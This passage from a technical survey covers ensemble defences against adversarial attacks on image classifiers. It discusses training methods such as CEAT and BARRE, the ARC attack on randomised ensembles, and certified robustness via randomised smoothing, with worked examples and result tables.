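Deng and Mu prove that two networks have a lower expected error on ambiguous pairs than one, whether the ensemble takes the average or the maximum of their outputs. The theorem applies to multilayer perceptrons and assumes much of the pattern in the example. For either picture in a pair, a network must have at least a 42.5% chance of getting that picture right with high confidence and the other one wrong with lower confidence. The pictures are also fixed, with no attacker searching for a change that fools the average, so the theorem explains better accuracy on difficult inputs more directly than it explains white-box robustness.

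Deng and Mu's training method, interactive global adversarial training (iGAT), extends existing ensemble defences. It computes adversarial examples against the whole ensemble, distributes the hardest ones among the members by a probabilistic rule, and adds a penalty aimed at the worst member's weaknesses. They applied it to four such defences and report improvements of up to 17% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under white-box and black-box attacks. That figure is the largest gain across many combinations, so it is a poor guide to the typical gain.

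### Training on the images that the others dispute

*Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT), which trains each member most heavily on the images that the other members disagree on. It does this because, in an ensemble of three, the third member decides the prediction when the other two disagree.

For each batch, CEAT computes adversarial images $\tilde x$ against the ensemble's average. Each member then trains on them with its own loss and its own optimiser, unlike in Grefenstette and colleagues' joint training. For member $a$, the loss includes the penalty

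$$\mu\, e^{\mu\,|h_b(\tilde x)-h_c(\tilde x)|}\;\|f_a(\tilde x)-f_a(x)\|^2,$$

where $h_b$ and $h_c$ are the probabilities that the other two members give the correct class, and $f_a$ is the output of member $a$. The squared term asks $a$ to answer the same way on the altered image as on the original, and the exponential sets how much this matters. With $\mu=5$, peers at 0.9 and 0.2 give the penalty a weight of about 166, while peers at 0.90 and 0.85 give it a weight of about 6. A similar penalty, with its own weight $\lambda$, pulls the member towards the correct label on clean images.

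Li and colleagues report these results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, close to 8/255.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| GAL | 79.6% | 34.7% |
| ADP | 84.2% | 36.1% |
| TRS | 80.4% | 39.1% |
| DVERGE | 85.4% | 44.3% |
| FASTEN | 81.2% | 47.7% |
| CEAT, weighted towards clean accuracy | 89.1% | 46.7% |
| CEAT, weighted towards robustness | 85.7% | 51.8% |

The figures for ADP, GAL and TRS come from versions that also use adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of ADP without adversarial training to 0% at about a third of this budget, so adversarial training probably accounts for nearly all of ADP's 36%. All three figures are below the 44.0% that Mądry and colleagues' single network kept under AutoAttack, although the comparison is rough because the architectures differ.

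CEAT's penalty could help even without the weighting, since training a single network to give the same answer on clean and altered images is sensible too. Li and colleagues have some evidence that the weighting matters. Applying the penalty to images on which the peers disagreed improved robustness, but applying it only to images on which they agreed did not. Adding their penalties to the older methods also raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 36.1% to 43.0% for ADP and from 34.7% to 44.2% for GAL. But the table compares only ensembles, so it doesn't show whether one larger network would have done as well.

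### One larger network for the same cost

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) made that comparison for MRBoost in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*. They measured computation as the number of arithmetic operations needed to classify one image, and robustness on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with ARC, an attack that works on both single networks and ensembles. ResNet-20, MobileNetV1 and ResNet-18 are standard image networks, listed here from fewest operations to most.

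| Classifier | Operations per image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-20 | 81 million | 73.2% | 42.0% |
| Four ResNet-20s, MRBoost | 324 million | 77.0% | 46.3% |
| One MobileNetV1 | 312 million | 79.0% | 46.2% |
| Four MobileNetV1s, MRBoost | 1.2 billion | 80.1% | 49.4% |
| One ResNet-18 | 1.1 billion | 81.0% | 48.7% |
| Four ResNet-18s, MRBoost | 4.4 billion | 85.1% | 52.2% |

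Boosting improves every network by three to four points. But a single MobileNetV1 is as robust as four boosted ResNet-20s and has better clean accuracy, with slightly less computation. A single ResNet-18 is within a point of four boosted MobileNetV1s. The returns also diminish quickly, and the fourth member adds nothing for ResNet-18 and MobileNetV1.

This seems to conflict with the results of Grefenstette and colleagues, whose jointly trained pair beat a single network of the same size by five points. Zhang and colleagues also report that MRBoost outperforms large networks trained as a whole. The choice of comparison network may explain part of the difference. Grefenstette and colleagues widened an already wide network, which may be a poor use of the extra parameters, while Dbouk and Shanbhag compared networks of different designs. Joint training may also work better than adding members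 one by one. The present evidence suggests that an ensemble can be a good way to enlarge a particular network, but that a larger network of another design is the better first choice when the amount of computation is fixed.

None of the ensembles in this section correctly classifies more than about 53% of CIFAR-10 images under attack at 8/255, while the best model in Bunzel's sample from RobustBench correctly classifies 75.28%. These experiments used mostly small networks and did not control for the size or training data of the leaderboard's models, so the gap cannot be attributed to ensembling. It does mean that the choice between one network and several has so far mattered much less than other differences between defences.

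### Choosing members with a gate

A gating network gives more weight to the members that suit each image, so in principle it could do better than a plain average. Grefenstette and colleagues tried one and found that it performed about as well as the average. Deng and Mu describe another variant, synergy-of-experts, which uses the answer of the most confident member.

An attacker can manipulate a member's confidence. Suppose three members give "cat" probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.01 on an attacked picture of a cat, with the rest on "dog". The average is 0.54, so the ensemble is still correct, but the third member is 99% confident in "dog", so using the most confident member's answer would give "dog". A gate that chooses one member is safe on an image only if no permitted change both fools a member and makes the gate choose it. Testing this requires attacking the gate and the members together.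 A gate that switches abruptly has no useful gradient, so the attacker needs a smooth substitute for it, as with rounding.

### Picking a member at random

A randomised ensemble runs only one member per query, so it uses no more computation than a single network. The attacker may know all the members and the probability of picking each one, but has to choose a change to the input before the random draw.

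Suppose change 1 to an image fools only member A, change 2 fools only member B, and no permitted change fools both. A defender who always uses the same member has an accuracy of 0 on this image. If the defender picks A with probability $\alpha$ and B otherwise, the attacker targets the member more likely to be picked, and accuracy is $1-\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)$. The highest accuracy is $\frac12$, at $\alpha=\frac12$.

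Random choice can also lower accuracy. If no permitted change to an image fools A but some change fools B, A alone has an accuracy of 1 on that image, and picking either member with equal probability lowers it to $\frac12$. If one change fools both members, accuracy is 0 whichever member the defender picks. The value of random choice therefore depends on how many images fall into each case.

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) treats defense against adversarial examples as a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender starts with a classifier $h_1$, the attacker finds the best attack on it, and the defender trains $h_2$ to do best against that attack. The paper's theorem gives conditions under which a mixture that uses $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h_2$ otherwise has a lower error than $h_1$ alone, even after the attacker adapts to the mixture.

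In this theorem, the attacker is penalized for the size of each change. One condition is $1-\alpha<\lambda\delta$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of distance and $\delta$ is a small distance. This suggests that the mixture helps because moving $\delta$ further to fool $h_2$ as well would gain the attacker at most $1-\alpha$, which is less than the added penalty $\lambda\delta$. Most image experiments set no penalty for changes within the size limit, so the theorem does not directly predict their results.

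Pinot and colleagues turned the idea into boosted adversarial training (BAT), which trains one network adversarially, then trains a second on adversarial examples crafted against the first. The defender uses the first network about nine times in ten. BAT appeared to raise robust accuracy by about 15 points over a single adversarially trained network, with no extra computation per query.

### Why PGD misses changes that work

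The attack behind that figure was already adaptive. It averaged the loss over the members, as in EOT, and could compute the average exactly because there were only two members. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the average loss is the wrong objective for the attack.

The two members from the previous section, with scores $x_1$ and $x_2$, are both correct at the point $(1,1)$. An attacker with an $L_2$ budget of 1.2 can move the point to $(-0.2,1)$, which fools the first member and lowers the accuracy of a randomised ensemble with equal probabilities to $\frac12$. PGD on the average loss instead moves both coordinates equally and ends at about $(0.15,0.15)$, where both members are still correct. A better search would not help, because this point maximises the average cross-entropy within the budget, at 0.62 compared with 0.56 at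 $(-0.2,1)$.

In general, for linear members with weights $w_i$ and probabilities $\alpha_i$, the gradient of the average loss is

$$g=-y\sum_i \alpha_i\lambda_i w_i,$$

where $y$ is the label, +1 or −1, and $\lambda_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on member $i$'s score. At each step, PGD is attacking a classifier with weights $\sum_i\alpha_i\lambda_i w_i$, which may not resemble any member that the defender uses. If two members have opposite weights, the sum can even be zero, and an attack that starts midway between their boundaries never moves. Training that pushes the members' gradients apart can therefore make a randomised ensemble look more robust without making it so.

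### How ARC works

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), targets the expected accuracy directly and considers the members one at a time. For linear members and a budget $\epsilon$, it works as follows.

1. Start with no change, $\delta=0$, and put the members in order, likeliest first.
2. For the next member, compute $g$, the direction of length 1 that fools it fastest, and $\zeta$, the distance to its decision boundary.
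3. Form the candidate $\hat\delta=\gamma(\delta+\beta g)$, where $\gamma$ scales the sum to the full budget. If the boundary is within reach, choose $\beta$ large enough that $\hat\delta$ fools this member whatever the earlier change $\delta$ was.
4. Compute the expected accuracy under $\hat\delta$. Replace $\delta$ with $\hat\delta$ unless that would raise the accuracy, then return to step 2.

For a member within reach, after the first, the value in step 3 is

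$$\beta=\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon-\zeta}\left|\frac{y\,w^\top\delta}{\|w\|}+\zeta\right|+\rho,$$

where $w$ is the member's weight vector and $\rho$ is a small constant, set to $0.05\epsilon$. In the example, ARC first moves by $(-1.2,0)$, which fools the first member. For the second, $\zeta=1$ and $\beta=6.06$, so the scaled candidate is about $(-0.23,-1.18)$. It fools the second member but releases the first. Expected accuracy stays at $\frac12$, which is the lowest possible here because fooling both takes a change of at least 1.41.

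Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that this version of ARC is consistent, meaning that if all the linear members are right and some permitted change fools at least one, ARC finds a change that lowers accuracy. PGD on the average loss has no such guarantee. But ARC may not find the most damaging change. If the budget in the example rises to 1.5, PGD moves to about $(-0.06,-0.06)$ and fools both members, while one pass of ARC again fools only one. An evaluator should run both attacks and keep the more damaging result for each image.

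Neural networks are not linear, so the full version of ARC approximates each member by a linear classifier around the current image. It then finds the nearest of that classifier's decision boundaries, takes a step of limited size and repeats the process, 20 times on CIFAR-10. Checking every boundary is slow with 100 classes, but searching only four made the attack about 14 times faster without weakening it.

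### What ARC did to randomised ensembles

The table gives results for BAT pairs under $L_\infty$ attacks. The attack budget is 4/255 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 8/255 on the other datasets. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset and network | Single network, PGD | BAT pair, PGD | BAT pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
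| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The apparent gain disappeared in every case. Zhang and colleagues, the designers of MRBoost, also broke BAT independently.

The 61.1% robust accuracy in the table for BAT's ResNet-20 pair on CIFAR-10 was impossible, given the robust accuracies of the two networks. The second network's is 0%, so some permitted change fools it on any image. On the share $r$ of images where the first network is robust, the attacker can fool the second and limit expected accuracy to 0.9, the probability of using the first network. On the other images, fooling the first network leaves at most 0.1. The ensemble's robust accuracy is therefore at most $0.9r+0.1(1-r)=0.1+0.8r$. For this pair, $r$ is at most 45.7%, so the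 ensemble's robust accuracy is at most about 46.5%.

The same arithmetic suggests that ARC was also too weak on SVHN. The first network alone was 49.0% accurate under ARC, so the pair's accuracy under a strong enough attack could be at most about 49%, which is below the 52.0% measured under ARC. An attacker could do better by attacking each member separately and keeping whichever change lowers the ensemble's accuracy more.

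Another warning sign was that adding a random start and restarts made PGD less effective. On the CIFAR-10 pair, the measured accuracy rose from 61.1% to 62.8% with a random start and to 63.0% with ten restarts. The restarts found higher losses, but a higher average loss did not mean a more successful attack, which Tramèr and colleagues describe as the loss not being consistent. Attacking only the first network worked better than the adaptive attacks when the defender used that network at least 80% of the time.

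Dbouk and Shanbhag also built a randomised ensemble from three DVERGE networks. Each network correctly classified about 87% of the adversarial examples aimed at another member but was fully vulnerable to attacks on itself. If no change fooled two members, picking one at random would keep accuracy near two-thirds. The ensemble's accuracy was 43.4% under PGD and 14.9% under ARC. The ARC result means that a single change fooled about 2.6 of the three members on average, even though attacks on one member rarely transferred to another.

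Ensembles had fewer weaknesses for an attacker to exploit when each member was adversarially trained. With eight separately trained ResNet-20s under an $L_2$ budget, the PGD and ARC attacks gave similar results, and picking a member at random improved robustness by less than three percentage points over a single network.

### When random choice helps

In their 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out exactly when two members are better than one. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the members' error rates under attack, and let $P$ be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either member but not both with the same change. Random choice beats the better member if and only if

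$$P>|\eta_1-\eta_2|,$$

and the best policy is then to pick each with probability $\frac12$, which gives an error rate of $\frac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-P)$. Otherwise, the defender should always use the better member.

For example, suppose attacks fool one member on 50% of images and the other on 60%. With $P=20\%$, random choice lowers the error rate to 45%. With $P=5\%$, it raises the error rate to 52.5%, so using the first member alone is better. The theorem also casts doubt on the original evaluation of BAT, which found a split of 0.9 to 0.1 to be best. With two members, such a split can never be the single best policy, so this result was a sign of a faulty attack.

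For $M$ members with error rates $\eta_1\le\dots\le\eta_M$, any randomised ensemble has an error rate $\eta$ that satisfies

$$\min_{k}\frac{\eta_k}{k}\;\le\;\eta\;\le\;\eta_M.$$

The upper limit means that random choice is never worse than the worst member, but averaging can be. Suppose attacks can fool member A on half of the images and member B on the other half, and a fooled member is so confident that it dominates the average. Then an attacker can fool the average on every image, while random choice keeps an accuracy of 50%.

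The lower limit shows how much random choice could achieve in principle. Five members, each with a robust accuracy of 42%, could reach up to 88.4% if no change to an input fooled more than one of them. In practice, the same change often fools several members, because adversarial examples transfer between networks.

### BARRE

Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to design a training method, BARRE. It is meant to keep every member's error rate low while making the members vulnerable to different changes.

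1. Train the first member with ordinary adversarial training.
2. Add a new member that starts as a copy of the latest one.
3. For each batch, attack the whole randomised ensemble, including the new member, and train only the new member on the results.
4. At intervals, recompute the probabilities of picking each member. Return to step 2 when the new member has finished training.

Including the new member in the attack fixes the flaw in BAT, whose second network was never trained on attacks against itself. The probabilities in step 4 come from a simple search. With three members, the best choice is always one of ten fixed combinations. With more than three, the method attacks the training images, measures how often each member fails and moves probability away from the members that fail most.

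The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under a slightly modified ARC. The ensembles have five members for the first two networks and four for ResNet-18.

| Network | One member | Separately trained members, picked at random | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 42.0% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.2% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 48.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |

Most of the gain comes from picking at random among robust networks trained separately, with no attempt to make them differ. BARRE itself adds between 0.3 and 1.6 points, and between 0.2 and 1.8 points on CIFAR-100.

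The stronger argument for BARRE is that, with four members, it matches MRBoost's robust accuracy to within about 0.1 points on all three networks while using a quarter of the computation per query. Four ResNet-20s trained with BARRE reach 46.4% robust accuracy with 81 million operations. One MobileNetV1 needs 312 million to reach about the same, though its clean accuracy is three points higher. BARRE saves computation only at classification, since the defender still has to train and store every member.

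All the BARRE figures may be too high, because they come from the team that designed both the defence and the attack, ARC, which does not always find the most damaging change. They also assume one random draw per image, although some attackers can repeat a query. In the two-member example with an accuracy of $\frac12$, an attacker who tries five times succeeds at least once 97% of the time. An image is safe from repeated attempts only if no permitted change fools any member, and the share of such images cannot exceed the robust accuracy of the weakest member.

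## Guarantees for ensembles under random noise

The robust accuracies reported for BARRE, CEAT and the other ensembles are upper bounds on their true robust accuracy. A certificate proves that no change within the budget alters a particular prediction. The share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and with a certificate, called certified accuracy, is therefore a lower bound. Gradient masking cannot inflate certified accuracy, since the proof does not depend on any attack.

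*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) divides certification methods into exact ones, which determine whether an adversarial example exists, and conservative ones, which either prove that none exists or are inconclusive. At the time, neither kind worked on a network large enough for ImageNet. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by certifying a different classifier built from the network.

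### Randomised smoothing

Take any classifier $f$. The smoothed classifier $g$ adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs $f$ on each copy and returns the commonest label:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c \Pr\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big), \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise is normally distributed, independent for each pixel value, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ gives the commonest label on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that $g$ gives the same answer for every change with an $L_2$ length below

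$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If $p_B=1-p_A$, the radius is simply $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma=0.5$, a $p_A$ of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.64 and a $p_A$ of 0.97 gives 0.94, so seven more percentage points under noise enlarge the radius by nearly half.

The proof asks how much damage a shift of the image could do. Suppose $f$ labels 90% of the noisy copies of a picture "cat", and an attacker changes the picture by $\delta$. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves by $\delta$ too. Among all classifiers that label 90% of the original cloud "cat", the one that loses most from this move has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with "dog" on the far side. That boundary starts $1.28\sigma$ from the picture, and the move brings the cloud closer to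 it, so the probability of "cat" falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, a change of length 0.5 lowers the worst-case probability of "cat" to 0.61, and a change of length 0.64 lowers it to 0.5, where "cat" loses its majority. Any other $f$ does at least as well, so the proof needs no assumptions about the network. The radius is the largest that $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone can justify, because the real $f$ might be that worst case.

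Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling.

1. Run $f$ on 100 noisy copies and note the commonest label.
2. Run $f$ on 100,000 fresh copies and count how often it gives that label.
3. Compute a lower limit for $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit exceeds ½, return the label and the radius it implies. Otherwise abstain.

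Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of giving too large a radius. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label, the lower limit is 0.897 and the radius at $\sigma=0.5$ is 0.63. With 900 out of 1,000, the radius would be about 0.56. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$.

The network has to train on noisy images because an ordinarily trained network misclassifies too many of them. More noise permits larger radii but obscures more of the image. On ImageNet, the best choice of $\sigma$ for a radius of 0.5 gave 49% certified accuracy and 67% clean accuracy, while the best choice for a radius of 3.0 gave 12% and 44%. A radius of 1.0 covers a change of 255 steps in a single pixel value, or of 8 steps in each of a thousand values.

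### Why averaging enlarges the radius

Earlier arguments for ensembles failed because the attacker could search for one change that fooled several members. In randomised smoothing, the attacker still chooses the change but cannot control the random noise added afterwards. The theorem depends only on how often the ensemble is right under this noise, which ordinary statistical methods can estimate.

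Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, answer it by looking at the margin, the score for the commonest class minus the score for another. A member's margin varies from one noisy copy to the next, and the member gives a different label whenever the margin drops below zero. Averaging the scores of $k$ similar members leaves the mean margin unchanged and multiplies its variance by

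$$\frac{1+\zeta(k-1)}{k},$$

where $\zeta$ is the correlation between the members' margins. If $\zeta=1$, the members vary together and averaging achieves nothing. If $\zeta=0$, the variance falls to $1/k$.

Suppose there are two classes, the margins are normally distributed, one member has a $p_A$ of 0.90, and $\zeta=0.4$. With $\sigma=0.5$, the result is as follows.

| Members | $p_A$ | Radius |
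|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.951 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.962 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.971 | 0.94 |
| No limit | 0.979 | 1.01 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few members, and the correlation between members limits the gain from adding more. Averaging also makes the ensemble wrong more often on images that its members usually misclassify. Ten members that are each right on 45% of noisy copies would together be right on 43%. This does not reduce the number of certificates for the correct label, because an image with $p_A$ below ½ could not be certified for that label anyway.

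Horváth and colleagues measured the average certified radius, counting the radius as zero for misclassified images. They used ten ResNet-110s on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.5$ and three ResNet-50s on ImageNet at $\sigma=1.0$. Some members were trained only on noisy images. Others were also trained to classify noisy copies of an image consistently, or with SmoothAdv, adversarial training against the smoothed classifier.

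| Dataset and training | One network | Ensemble | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise only | 0.535 | 0.648 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 0.708 | 0.756 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 0.707 | 0.730 | 3% |
| ImageNet, noise only | 0.875 | 0.968 | 11% |
| ImageNet, consistency | 1.022 | 1.108 | 8% |
| ImageNet, SmoothAdv | 1.011 | 1.065 | 5% |

The reported gains from 3 to 10 members are 5% to 21%, though the SmoothAdv ensemble on CIFAR-10 gains less. The gain is largest for the simplest training method, probably because the other methods already make each network steadier and leave less variance for averaging to remove.

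Adding members also increased the expected radius more than adding samples did. In one worked case, replacing a single ResNet-20 with fifty raised it by 191%, while giving the single network fifty times as many noisy copies raised it by 28%. More samples only make the estimate of $p_A$ more precise, whereas more members raise $p_A$ itself. Three ResNet-20s trained on noisy images also beat one ResNet-110 with about twice as many parameters. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's comparisons under attack, the larger network tended to do better, so ensembling seems better suited to smoothing than to adversarial training, at least within this family of networks.

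### Which average, and in which order

Equal weights can hurt an ensemble whose members differ in quality. Suppose two members have the same mean margin and vary independently, one with a variance of 4 and the other with 0.5. Their plain average has a variance of 1.125, so the steadier member would do better alone. Weights of 1/9 and 8/9 reduce the variance to 0.44, slightly below the steadier member's 0.5.

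*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2020) learns one set of weights from training data. It proves that the weights learned by its method, SWEEN, are close to the best possible, but only for ensembles with many members. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) instead derives weights for each input and combines members from different training methods. Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers both schemes because it allows any base classifier. When weights vary by input, however, the ensemble must recompute them from each noisy copy, or the theorem's guarantee no longer applies to the classifier in use.

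SWEEN relies on smoothing and averaging commuting for probabilities. Averaging the members' probabilities and then smoothing gives the same result as smoothing each member and then averaging. The order does matter when the members output labels. Suppose three members each label 80% of noisy copies correctly, with independent mistakes. If they vote on every noisy copy, the majority is right on 89.6% of copies, which gives a radius of 0.63 at $\sigma=0.5$. If the ensemble instead counts each member's labels separately and averages the three shares, $p_A$ stays at 80% and the radius at 0.42. The ensemble should therefore take a majority vote on each noisy copy before counting labels.

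Combining the members' existing certificates is riskier. A cascade runs its members in turn and returns the first certified answer. Suppose member A certifies "cat" on a picture. On a slightly changed picture, A must still answer "cat", but it may no longer certify that answer. The cascade then moves on to member B and returns "dog" if B certifies it. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal et al., 2022) shows that the certificates used for cascades are unsound for this kind of reason. An ensemble of certified members is itself certified only if the proof covers the rule that combines them.

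### Diversity-regularised training

Averaging similar networks leaves their correlation in place. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, looked for conditions under which an ensemble is certifiably more robust than its members. (This is a different group from the designers of DVERGE.) For an equally weighted ensemble, let $m$ be the average margin of the correct class over a rival class, and $G$ the length of the average gradient of that margin. If every member is $\beta$-smooth, as defined for TRS, the ensemble is robust within radius $r$ if, for every rival class,

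$$G\le \frac{m}{r}-\beta r.$$

Any ensemble that is robust within $r$ must satisfy the weaker condition $G\le m/r+\beta r$. For linear members, $\beta$ is zero, so the two conditions coincide and $m/G$ is the distance to the decision boundary. Large margins make the ensemble more robust, and so do gradients that point in different directions, because such gradients partly cancel and make $G$ smaller.

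If two members each have a margin of 0.6 and a gradient of length 1, and $\beta=0.5$, the first condition guarantees each member a radius of 0.48. If the gradients are at right angles, $G$ falls to 0.71 and the pair's radius rises to 0.60. If they point the same way, the pair's radius stays at 0.48. The second condition doesn't rule out any radius in this example, so the two conditions together can leave a wide range of radii undecided.

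In practice the theorem guides training but does not supply the certificates. Smoothing the members' probabilities gives $\beta=2/\sigma^2$, and a margin cannot exceed 1, so the first condition cannot hold beyond $r=\sigma/\sqrt2$, or 0.35 at $\sigma=0.5$. The published certificates cover much larger radii because they come from Cohen and colleagues' theorem, applied with the ensemble as the base classifier.

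Diversity-regularised training (DRT) adds two penalties for each pair of members that both classify a noisy image correctly. The first is the length of the sum of their margin gradients, $\|\nabla m_i+\nabla m_j\|_2$. For gradients of length 1, it is 2 if they point the same way, 1.41 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are opposite. This penalty also falls when the gradients shrink, whereas GAL penalised only the angle between them. The second penalty is $-(m_i+m_j)$, which rewards large margins.

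The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ensembles of three, all with SmoothAdv training.

| $L_2$ radius | One network | Three, averaged | Three, averaged, with DRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.9% | 71.8% | 72.6% |
| 0.5 | 54.4% | 57.8% | 60.2% |
| 1.0 | 34.8% | 36.2% | 39.5% |
| 1.5 | 21.9% | 24.2% | 30.3% |
| 2.0 | 15.7% | 16.0% | 20.3% |

Plain averaging adds at most about three points of certified accuracy, and DRT adds up to six more at larger radii. The gains on ImageNet were smaller. Compared with a single network, DRT raised certified accuracy at a radius of 3.0 from 20.4% to 23.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 54.6% to 49.8%. Yang and colleagues also adapted ADP and GAL to smoothing, and DRT's certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 was 6 to 10 points higher than theirs at large radii. ADP's original robustness disappeared under better attacks, but these gains are certified,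 so no attack can remove them. Diversity therefore has a modest benefit here.

### CEAR

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, June 2026), the most recent smoothed ensemble considered here, mixes certified and uncertified techniques. It trains five networks on the softened class probabilities of other networks. Each of the five gets its own level of training noise, within 50% of a common value. The ensemble combines their probabilities using either an average weighted by each member's certified accuracy on held-out data or the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the members' predictions. A single extreme member can barely move the geometric median.

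CEAR's only theorem is Cohen and colleagues' result applied to an ensemble as the base classifier. It makes the certificates valid, but it doesn't show that varied noise, softened labels or either voting rule enlarges the radius. The evidence that they do is experimental. The table compares CEAR's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.5$ with that of Horváth and colleagues' 2021 ensembles.

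| Classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, in CEAR's tests | 38% | 15% | 5% |
| SWEEN, in CEAR's tests | 44% | 20% | 8% |
| CEAR, weighted average | 44% | 23% | 10% |
| CEAR, geometric median, same noise level for all | 44% | 25% | 11% |
| Horváth and colleagues, ten members, noise only | 49.8% | 29.8% | 15.0% |
| Horváth and colleagues, ten members, consistency | 49.4% | 38.6% | 26.2% |

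CEAR improves on its own baselines by a few points but does not match the older ensembles, which had twice as many members. The benefit of varied noise is uncertain. At $\sigma=0.5$, the version without it did slightly better at the two larger radii. At $\sigma=1.0$, the full method with the weighted average did better, scoring 20% against 16% at a radius of 1.0.

Some of the published figures look wrong. Certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius, yet the published figures for the single network on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, increase from 7% at a radius of 0.4 to 9% at 0.5. On CIFAR-10, one version of CEAR has a certified accuracy of 5% at a radius of four times $\sigma$, where every other entry is zero.

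Sadig and colleagues also report that attacks on CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03 succeeded 46% of the time against CEAR, compared with 60% against SWEEN and 97% against a single smoothed network. But they computed each attack on one member at a time, so the ensemble figures mostly measure how well attacks on one member transfer to the whole ensemble, while the single network was attacked directly. They also used only the three gradient-based parts of AutoAttack, against a defence that adds noise to obscure its gradients. The certificates remain valid, but the attack results give little evidence of how the ensembles would perform against an attacker who targets the whole ensemble.

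### Cost, distance and the gap to empirical robustness

Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, using a single graphics card. An ensemble multiplies the computation by its number of members, so a SWEEN ensemble of 100 networks would need about ten million network evaluations per image. Horváth and colleagues reduce the computation for a radius fixed in advance by sampling in stages and stopping as soon as the outcome is clear. They also skip the remaining members when the first five predict the same class. For ten ResNet-110s, this cut certification time by a factor of 67 at a radius of 0.25 and 12 at a radius of 1.5, with no loss of accuracy.

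Predicting without a certificate takes much less computation. On ImageNet at $\sigma=0.25$, a prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can exploit the abstentions by moving an image almost to its certified radius, where the top two labels are nearly tied, so that the classifier often abstains but rarely gives a wrong label.

The guarantee also depends on how the budget measures distance. Gaussian noise gives certificates for $L_2$ changes, but most attacks on image ensembles use $L_\infty$. On CIFAR-10, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces an $L_2$ change of length $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74$. A certificate with a radius of 1.75 therefore covers the whole $L_\infty$ budget, but it guarantees more than necessary because it also covers many changes that the budget forbids, such as larger changes to a few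 pixels. Edges in a graph are either present or absent, so graph certificates need other kinds of noise or votes among subgraphs.

At that radius, the best of Horváth and colleagues' ensembles at $\sigma=0.5$ certified 25.0% of CIFAR-10 images in 2021, and CEAR's best figure in 2026 was 10%. Mądry and colleagues' single network kept 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and the best model in Bunzel's 2026 sample kept 75.28%. The first two figures are lower bounds and the last two are upper bounds, so the smoothed ensembles may be more robust than the comparison suggests. However, they are less accurate on clean images. The ensemble with the 25.0% figure classified only 52.4% of images correctly when it had no radius to certify, compared with 93.6% for Bunzel's leading model.

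## What an attacker can change in a graph

An attacker can add or delete edges in a graph, change the features of existing nodes, or inject new nodes. In a citation network, that could mean adding a reference, rewriting an abstract, or uploading a fake paper. An edge is either present or absent, so an attack on edges is a short list of discrete choices, whereas an attack on an image can shift every pixel slightly.

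Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, count edge and feature changes against a single budget $\Delta$:

$$\sum_{u,v}|X_{uv}-X'_{uv}|+\sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}|\le\Delta,$$

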